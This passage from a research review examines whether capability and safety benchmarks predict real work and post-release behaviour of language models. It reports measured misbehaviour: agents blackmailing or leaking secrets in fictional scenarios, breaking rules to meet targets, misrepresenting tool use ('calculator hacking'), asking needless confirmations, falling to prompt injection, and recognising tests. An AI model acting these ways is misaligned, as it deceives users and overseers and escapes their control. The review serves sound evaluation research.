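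*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a much cheaper test for each occupation could predict its GDPval scores. The researchers had a language model play workers in 43 of GDPval's occupations and write 50 requests per occupation that those workers might send to a chatbot. Ten models answered the requests, and another language model judged the answers. Writing the requests cost less than $1,000, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval's tasks.

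Scores on the occupational tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupation. In most cases, the tests predicted GDPval at least as well as general benchmarks did, but only seven of the nine comparisons were statistically significant. This modestly supports choosing a benchmark that resembles the job. Zhu's earlier finding that an average of other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in economic ones suggests that general scores are already fairly informative across a wide range of models.

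The ten models ranged from small, cheap models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Wan and colleagues left out some expensive frontier models to save money. With ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for one occupation has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.91, and an average over 43 occupations still rests on the same ten models. If scores varied half as widely among a shortlist of models, the correlation would fall to about 0.41. In a random pair, the model with the higher score would then also score higher on GDPval about 63% of the time, down from 73%.

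In another of their comparisons, models' rankings depended more on how the researchers had produced the questions than on which work activity the questions covered. For each of 20 activities, they made one test from real chatbot requests and another from invented ones. The two tests for the same activity had an average rank correlation of 0.67, while tests made from invented requests about different activities correlated at 0.86. The occupational tests may have predicted GDPval well partly because both ask for written work, while many general benchmarks ask for a single correct answer.

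### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to the market because its projects are real freelance jobs. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives the model a score of 41.3%. The table compares this with other scores from the same page, in per cent.

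| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (mergeable code) | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 83.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 66.1 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
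| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 |

Fable 5.2 leads every row, but the order of the other three models varies. FrontierCode and AutomationBench rank all four in the same order as the freelance projects. Fable 5.1 is second on AA-Briefcase but came last on the freelance projects. The leader can also depend on the scoring rule. When judges compared AA-Briefcase answers directly, Opus 5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5.2, with Elo ratings of 1800 and 1785.

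The Intelligence Index also puts Fable 5.2 first, six or seven points above Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which tied on September's version of the index, are close on the freelance projects too. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that comparisons in September were quoting an outdated version of the index, in which Fable 5.1 led Astra 66 to 61. A buyer relying on those figures would have wrongly expected Fable 5.1 to do better freelance work than Astra.

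The top models ranked in the same order on paid freelance projects as on the index, but the lead was larger. A gap of six or seven points on the index corresponded to 20 points on the projects, nearly double the success rate. One possible reason is that a client needs the whole project to be right. Suppose a project has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 86% of the time would complete 22% of projects, while one that gets each step right 91.5% of the time would complete 41%.

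Three models are too few to show how well the index predicts paid work in general, and with a sample that small, Fisher's formula gives an infinite standard error. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are also only half a point apart on the Remote Labor Index, far too close to rank reliably. The two rankings of Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Astra therefore clearly agree only on which model comes first, which would happen one time in three by chance. Adding Fable 5.1 helps little, because it comes from the same developer as two of the others.

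The results for these three models do show, however, that a gap of a few points at the top of a general index can accompany a large difference in realistic work. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 would be more than four standard errors even if the benchmark had only 200 projects. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the lead either, since Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at high effort, below its maximum, and the other models at the highest effort available.

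### What users report

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI staff's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. The index could still have ranked all six correctly, since this result concerns the absolute quality of their work. But an employer can't treat first place on an index as evidence that a model's work needs no checking.

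Users' impressions suggest that the models' ranking matters more for some jobs than for others. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic likewise advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. If two models both do a simple job well, there is almost no difference for their scores to predict. One commentator's opinion and a seller's advice are weak evidence, but Anthropic has no obvious motive to steer customers away from its more expensive model.

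A model's speed can also matter more than its score. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis index and more than four minutes to begin its output. O'Shei considers it better suited to overnight work than to conversation. A support team that needs answers within seconds could find the top-ranked model the least useful on its shortlist.

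Wan and colleagues had a language model simulate workers and estimate how much time a chatbot could save on each of thousands of tasks, then compared the estimates with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. The estimates partly matched usage. Of the tasks with noticeable usage, 73% had an estimated saving of at least a quarter of the worker's time, against roughly 35% of the other tasks. But 79% of the tasks with savings that large had little or no Claude usage. Privacy rules and company software that a chatbot can't reach are among the obstacles, so low usage doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability. The comparison also ranks tasks, not models, so it can't show whether users move to the model with the higher score.

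Wan and colleagues cite several studies that found meaningful productivity gains from AI and a few that did not. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. Someone who read those scores as the share of real work that AI could do would have expected the developers to work faster.

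### The best case for capability scores

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, February 2025) objected that few benchmarks came with evidence that high scores went with success on real tasks. Some evidence now exists. Scores on occupational tests predict GDPval scores moderately well, and agents mostly keep their ranking when the scaffold changes. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, while general capability scores also rose. If benchmark progress had come only from training for the tests, performance on freelance projects should not have improved so much, unless developers had trained for those too.

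Several of the most discouraging results could also have explanations other than a failure of the benchmarks. The near-zero correlation in the industrial competition came from 13 systems, all built on one model, with 11 scenarios per test. The merge study found that scores were far off in absolute terms, but it could not establish that they ranked models wrongly. Pooling more evidence can improve predictions, although Hardy and colleagues caution that the advantage of their pooled estimates was not conclusive on any single outside benchmark.

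The case that capability scores predict work outside the benchmark is strongest when models differ widely or when one has a large lead on several kinds of test, as Claude Fable 5.2 does over Opus 5.5. Uneven errors in grading, code quality or speed could easily reverse a lead of one or two points. The case is weakest for predicting how well a model will perform in absolute terms, where the errors are large and go in both directions. Merge rates were well below test scores, while an airline benchmark understated what agents could do.

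A company choosing between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 needs to know how often each model would complete the company's jobs, as well as which model is better, because the price it should pay depends on those success rates. If the jobs resembled the projects in the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 would complete 1.9 times as many as Opus 5.5, so each finished project would cost less as long as an attempt cost less than 1.9 times as much. If the jobs were easy enough for Opus 5.5 to complete 95% and Fable 5.2 97%, an attempt with Fable 5.2 would be worth only about 2% more. In both cases, the cost of finding and repairing failed work would make the more reliable model worth more.

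## Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another and differ from capability tests

A company choosing among a few capable models may also want the one least likely to cause harm. Safety scores can help with that choice only if they contain information that capability scores don't. A company that relies on one safety benchmark also needs to know whether a different model would have scored best on another.

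### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. It used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU.

1. Rescale the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Take the first principal component of the 12 scores, which captured 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score.
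3. Express every safety score so that higher means safer, and calculate its rank correlation with the capability score.

The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
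| MT-Bench | Its conversation matches human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists wording meant to defeat its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

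For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A developer could raise its score on these just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

Small differences in what a benchmark counts can decide whether its scores follow capability. BBQ tests social bias with questions about people from different groups. In its ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so an unbiased model should say it can't tell. Scores on this version correlated with capability at −0.37. In the other version, the text contains the answer, so careful reading is enough, and the correlation was 0.77. In newer data, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that BBQ accuracy ranked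 models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

Measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, differ in the same way. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

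This study covered a very wide range of old models, from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 to models such as Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, all far behind the current frontier.

### What is left among equally capable models

A safety score that correlates with capability at 0.82 shares about 67% of its variance with capability (0.82²). Among equally capable models, only the other 33% remains, and some of that is measurement error. If the benchmark's reliability across the full panel is 0.90, error accounts for 10 of those 33 points, so reliability among equally capable models is 23/33, or 0.70. If reliability across the full panel is 0.80, reliability among equally capable models is 0.39, and most of the variation in their scores would be due to chance.

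A safety benchmark that correlates strongly and negatively with capability provides just as little separate information about safety as one with a strong positive correlation. WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing because more capable models get worse scores. But a WMDP ranking mostly lists the least capable models first, so it does little to show which of several equally capable models is safer.

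Comparing models within a narrow range of capability lowers a benchmark's correlation with capability, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the benchmark measures something separate. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.40 as low. By the formula for direct selection, a correlation of 0.82 falls to 0.39 when the restriction ratio is 0.3. A benchmark that mostly measures capability could therefore fall below their threshold in a study of only leading models.

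*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents choose dangerous tools when they have the chance. Its safety score correlated at about 0.10 with LMArena ratings, which come from users' votes. Narrow range is a less likely explanation for this result, because the restriction ratio would have to be about 0.07 to reduce a correlation of 0.82 to 0.10. The benchmark therefore probably measures something other than general capability.

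### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models to find out whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another.

- R-Judge gives a model 571 records of what agents did and asks it to label each one safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.
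- AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, in a simulated workplace.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests.

The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They are therefore at least a year behind the late-2026 frontier and much more varied than a shortlist of frontier models.

The audit's firmest finding concerns R-Judge's official score, F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

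F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was 0.702, barely above the program's.

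The choice of score also determines whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16.

The benchmarks ranked the models very differently. AgentDojo had results for only five models, so the comparison covers the other three benchmarks and the 18 models that completed them. The table shows four of these models. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean safer models.

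| Model | R-Judge, safe records recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well partly because it can't complete the task.

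The first seven models seemed to show a trade-off between recognising safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would reach 0.5 about as often, and 0.64 about one time in seven. The correlation for 18 models is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

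A shortage of questions can't explain why the benchmarks disagree. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's questions into random halves and compared the models' scores on the two halves. The estimated reliability of all three benchmarks was at least 0.96, so random error from the choice of questions would barely have lowered the correlations between them.

### What the safety scores add to knowledge scores

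The audit also compared the safety benchmarks with three other measures, after adjusting for each model's performance on knowledge tests, measured by a combined MMLU and GPQA score. The method is similar to date adjustment, but it uses ranks and replaces the release date with this score.

One outcome was success at customer service tasks in τ²-Bench, which correlated with knowledge alone at 0.60. After the adjustment, the safety scores' correlations with task success ranged from −0.23 to 0.19, and none was distinguishable from zero. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.62. The interval for AgentHarm ran from −0.79 to 0.23, so a substantial trade-off between safety and usefulness remains possible. Even a correlation of zero would not count against the safety benchmarks, because they aren't supposed to measure customer service.

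AgentHarm scores predicted the results of a jailbreak test that gave each model 50 forbidden requests in three kinds of wording meant to defeat its refusals. The adjusted correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This is reasonable evidence that both tests measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests. However, OpenAI models graded both tests, so they could share grading errors. Two models also had no valid AgentHarm result, and the interval would include zero if both had scored as very safe.

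The third outcome was how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios where these would serve its goals. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with this outcome was 0.13, and no safety benchmark clearly predicted it. A model that refuses harmful requests may therefore still take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

Wang and colleagues later expanded the panel for the blackmail and jailbreak tests to about 40 models from 12 developers, including some 2026 models. Models with similar knowledge scores often behaved very differently. For example, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. These tests therefore provide the kind of information that Ren and colleagues found missing from many safety benchmarks.

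After scores were adjusted for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail test and more than half in the jailbreak test. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on the jailbreak test. A buyer can use such a test to spot a risky model from a less careful developer, but it may not separate two models from these companies.

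### Reversed rankings among newer models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This panel is closer to the frontier than the audit's main panel, but the three models named here have since had successors, and the panel also includes small open models such as GPT-OSS-20B.

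The safety benchmarks were AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent will break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. The table gives unsafe results in per cent for six of the models, with 95% intervals. Higher percentages are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 (1–13) | 100 (98–100) | 24 (16–34) |
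| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 (2–16) | 100 (98–100) | 12 (6–20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 (2–16) | 100 (98–100) | 45 (35–56) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 (1–13) | 50 (43–56) | 36 (26–47) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 (11–33) | 97 (94–98) | 30 (21–41) |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 (60–84) | 40 (34–46) | 67 (56–76) |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest of the 12 models on ODCV-Bench but tied for least safe on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate of misconduct on ODCV-Bench, but 42% of InjecAgent's attacks on it succeeded. It couldn't complete AgentHarm.

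Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which compares several rankings at once:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Kendall's W measures how similarly several benchmarks rank the same models, based on how much the models' rank totals vary. It is 1 if every benchmark gives the same order, and with four benchmarks it averages 0.25 if the rankings are unrelated. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10. Unrelated rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. Recalculating W from the published scores with the usual correction for ties gives about 0.19, which is still below the average for unrelated rankings.

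Two of the four benchmarks barely separated the models, so they provide little evidence about whether the benchmarks agree. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models scored zero. On AgentHarm, Grok 4.20 was clearly worse than the rest, but the other ten scored between 4% and 20%, with overlapping intervals. Most of the evidence therefore comes from AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, which ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Kendall's tau between them was −0.53, but this was not significant after correction for the six pairs of benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared.

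The AgentDojo scores also need an independent check. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks, but nearly all of the 250 AgentDojo attacks on each model succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute the successful attacks to highly capable agents following every instruction, including the hidden ones. They note that the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's simulated workspaces, with a tau of at least 0.76 between any two workspaces.

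Scores recorded in the wrong direction would produce the same pattern and agree across workspaces just as well, though the pattern alone doesn't prove such a mistake. Reversing the AgentDojo scores would raise W to about 0.56 and make the four benchmarks agree significantly, so the paper's main conclusion depends heavily on that one column of results.

### How much depends on the scorer

A capability test can often check an answer against a key, but a safety benchmark usually needs a judgment about whether a response is harmful. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much that judgment matters. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests, all based on AI providers' usage policies, and applied each benchmark's scorer to the prompts from all five, which gave 25 combinations. A scorer is a judge model with its instructions, rating scale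 and threshold.

Thirteen open models each answered every prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four labelled between about 12% and 45% unsafe.

The share of answers scored as unsafe varied more when only the scorer changed (a typical standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when only the prompts changed (9.9 points). The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

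A scorer that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change their order, so rankings need a separate check. With the ForbiddenQuestions scorer excluded, Gemma-2 was always among the three safest of the 13 models, and two models whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. The order shifted much more in the middle, where one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions.

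These models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are far from the frontier. The altered models also make the bottom of the ranking easy to identify. A buyer's shortlist is unlikely to include an altered model, so a ranking of the shortlisted models would probably be more like the middle of this ranking, which was unstable.

Question format can also change how leading models rank. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models current in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On identical sycophancy questions, the average safety score was 19.6 points higher with open-ended answers than with multiple choice. GPT-5.2 scored highest on multiple choice, and Opus 4.6 on open-ended answers. A model graded the open-ended answers, while the multiple-choice answers were checked against a key, so the difference combines the effects of format and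 scoring.

The scaffold also affected safety scores. One scaffold split each question into parts, had the model answer each part separately, then combined the answers. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8.

### Whether one overall safety score is reliable

A buyer might average several benchmarks to try to get around these disagreements. Gringras estimated how reliable such an average would be, using four benchmarks that covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The estimate is a generalizability coefficient, G, which works like Hardy and colleagues' reliability formula with benchmarks in place of tasks. If G were 1, another set of benchmarks and scaffolds would give the same ranking.

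Gringras found a generalizability coefficient (G) of 0.25. The lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds added about 4.5 points of noise. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five models, after Gringras excluded Gemini 3 Pro for missing results. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the average could be anywhere from useless to quite reliable. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised G to 0.58, while using the data from before the exclusions lowered it to 0. On the main estimate, using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to only 0.51.

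This panel consists mostly of leading models, so a low value is partly expected regardless of how good the benchmarks are. The same benchmarks could give a much more reliable average across a group that also included models from careless developers.

Two other studies found more agreement among safety scores. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared several models on 33 evaluations of problems such as deception, harmful compliance and unsafe medical advice. A few factors accounted for much of the variation in scores. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 kinds of behaviour within one framework and found a general factor similar to the one for capability.

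A general factor can also arise from a shared method. If one judge model grades all 37 behaviours and is biased toward one model's style, that model will score better on all of them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept. A shared method is less likely to explain the result for the 33 evaluations, which had many different formats. But as with capability, a factor that is strong in a varied group of models may be weak among a few leading ones.

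### Different properties or poor measurement

Safety benchmarks may disagree because they measure different properties, or because they measure badly. A low correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to tell. Tests of the same property should agree even when their methods differ, and they should agree more than tests of different properties that share a method.

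By this standard, some of the disagreement looks real. AgentHarm scores predicted scores on the jailbreak test, which also measures compliance with harmful requests, much better than they predicted blackmail. An agent that ignores hidden instructions may still help with fraud, since its developer may have trained it well to do the first but not to refuse the second. Li and colleagues compared benchmarks for different hazards, so even if all their scores are correct, reversed rankings don't show that any of the benchmarks is faulty.

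Poor measurement is a better explanation when benchmarks for the same hazard give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared 39 safety benchmarks grouped under seven concepts. Benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. A narrow range of models can't easily explain this, because the 53 models had between half a billion and 685 billion parameters. Part of the reason may be that a word such as "bias" covers several separate problems. The paper also cautions that weak agreement doesn't by itself make a benchmark invalid.

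Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the same idea to ten categories of harm. For fraud, model rankings correlated at 0.84 across benchmarks, slightly above the 0.81 between fraud and other categories within one benchmark. The correlation across benchmarks was the higher of the two in only three other categories, each time by less than 0.01. For privacy, it was 0.29, against 0.69 between privacy and other categories within one benchmark. The privacy rankings therefore depended more on the benchmark than on the category. Many disputed answers explained something sensitive, such as how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, without giving usable steps. Some scorers counted all such explanations as unsafe, and others did not.

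Both explanations are therefore partly right, but they call for different responses. When benchmarks measure different hazards, a buyer should choose the one closest to the harm that matters instead of averaging them. The buyer can't rely on either benchmark if they disagree about the same hazard, at least until someone finds out why. For example, a company that wants an agent to read customers' e-mail should care most about prompt injection, but in Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfectly safe on one prompt injection test and completely unsafe on the other.

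## Whether safety tests predict behaviour after release

Records of how models behave with real users could show which of two conflicting safety tests to trust, but they are the hardest evidence to obtain. Usually only the model's developer has them, so people who design safety tests seldom find out whether the results predict behaviour after release. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, some of whom didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. Those working in industry relied on user logs, user feedback and attempts to provoke bad behaviour rather than published benchmarks.

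Misbehaviour is also rare in ordinary use, so measuring its rate takes a lot of data. If a model helps extremists in 5 of every 100,000 replies and its successor does so in 7.5, an analyst would need about 1.6 million replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A benchmark can use only a few hundred prompts because it chooses ones that are likely to cause failures, but its failure rate then doesn't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently with users than in a test if it detects that it is being tested.

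### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has the necessary records, and in July 2026 its researchers published the most direct study so far. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-step method.

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
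2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader, a language model with fixed instructions, count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

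The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest test, because Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at how the model behaved in use. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After making the simulation more realistic, they registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

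The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API that other companies use to build products. Its results therefore apply more to ordinary chat than to work a company might give an agent.

### Where the forecasts succeeded and failed

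The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
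| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become about three times as common, but it missed a similar increase in encouraging emotional reliance. It also underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. This is when the model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had run a search.

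Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard difficult-prompt tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, the real rate in one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven cases (54%), and the simulation did so in 12 (92%).

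Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test was saturated and couldn't detect the rise in the real rate from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without extremism, the difficult prompts were right in seven of ten cases and the simulation was right in nine. The remaining difference comes entirely from two releases, in the category of help with violent wrongdoing.

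In five of the 13 cases, the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, five such cases would all favour the same one about one time in 16. The simulation's advantage is therefore plausible but not firmly established, especially since the same categories recur from release to release. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 74% of the time and the difficult prompts 59%.

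Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the preregistered measure was slightly worse. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Its median error was a factor of about 1.5, almost the same as when assuming no change.

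In six of nine categories, the simulation beat rate estimates based on the difficult prompts. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation of their hypothesis because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. The same comparison was not significant when it used the forecasts registered before release.

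To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so new kinds of user request could not explain any remaining difference from the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, but the study includes no later forecast that tests the fix.

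The same grader produced both the forecasts and the actual rates. If it misses half of all harassment, both figures will be half what they should be, and the forecast can still look accurate. The study therefore shows how well the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts, which may differ from the harm that users experience.

### What a correlation of 0.91 leaves out

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The wide-range problem applies here too, because rates differ so much between categories. GPT-5.4, for example, stated made-up facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in a test, the rarest category. Forecasts get a high correlation just by separating common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones, and which kinds are common hardly changes from one model to the next.

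Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts correlate at 0.88 with the actual rates published for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's old rates, used as the forecast instead, correlate at 0.87.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how its behaviour will change. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is only 0.39, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.71. Leaving out calculator hacking alone raises the correlation to 0.73. Even that figure may be somewhat too high, because both changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rate, and any random error in that rate moves them in the same direction.

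The real rates also change while a model is in use. In most categories, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A forecast that is accurate for one month can therefore be wrong for another, even if the model is the same. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which might reduce the error.

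All these comparisons are between successive OpenAI models, but buyers usually have to choose between companies. Outsiders could replay public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. The same method could compare models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the researchers could check its forecasts only against ChatGPT.

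### When a model suspects a test

To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py gave the tests away.

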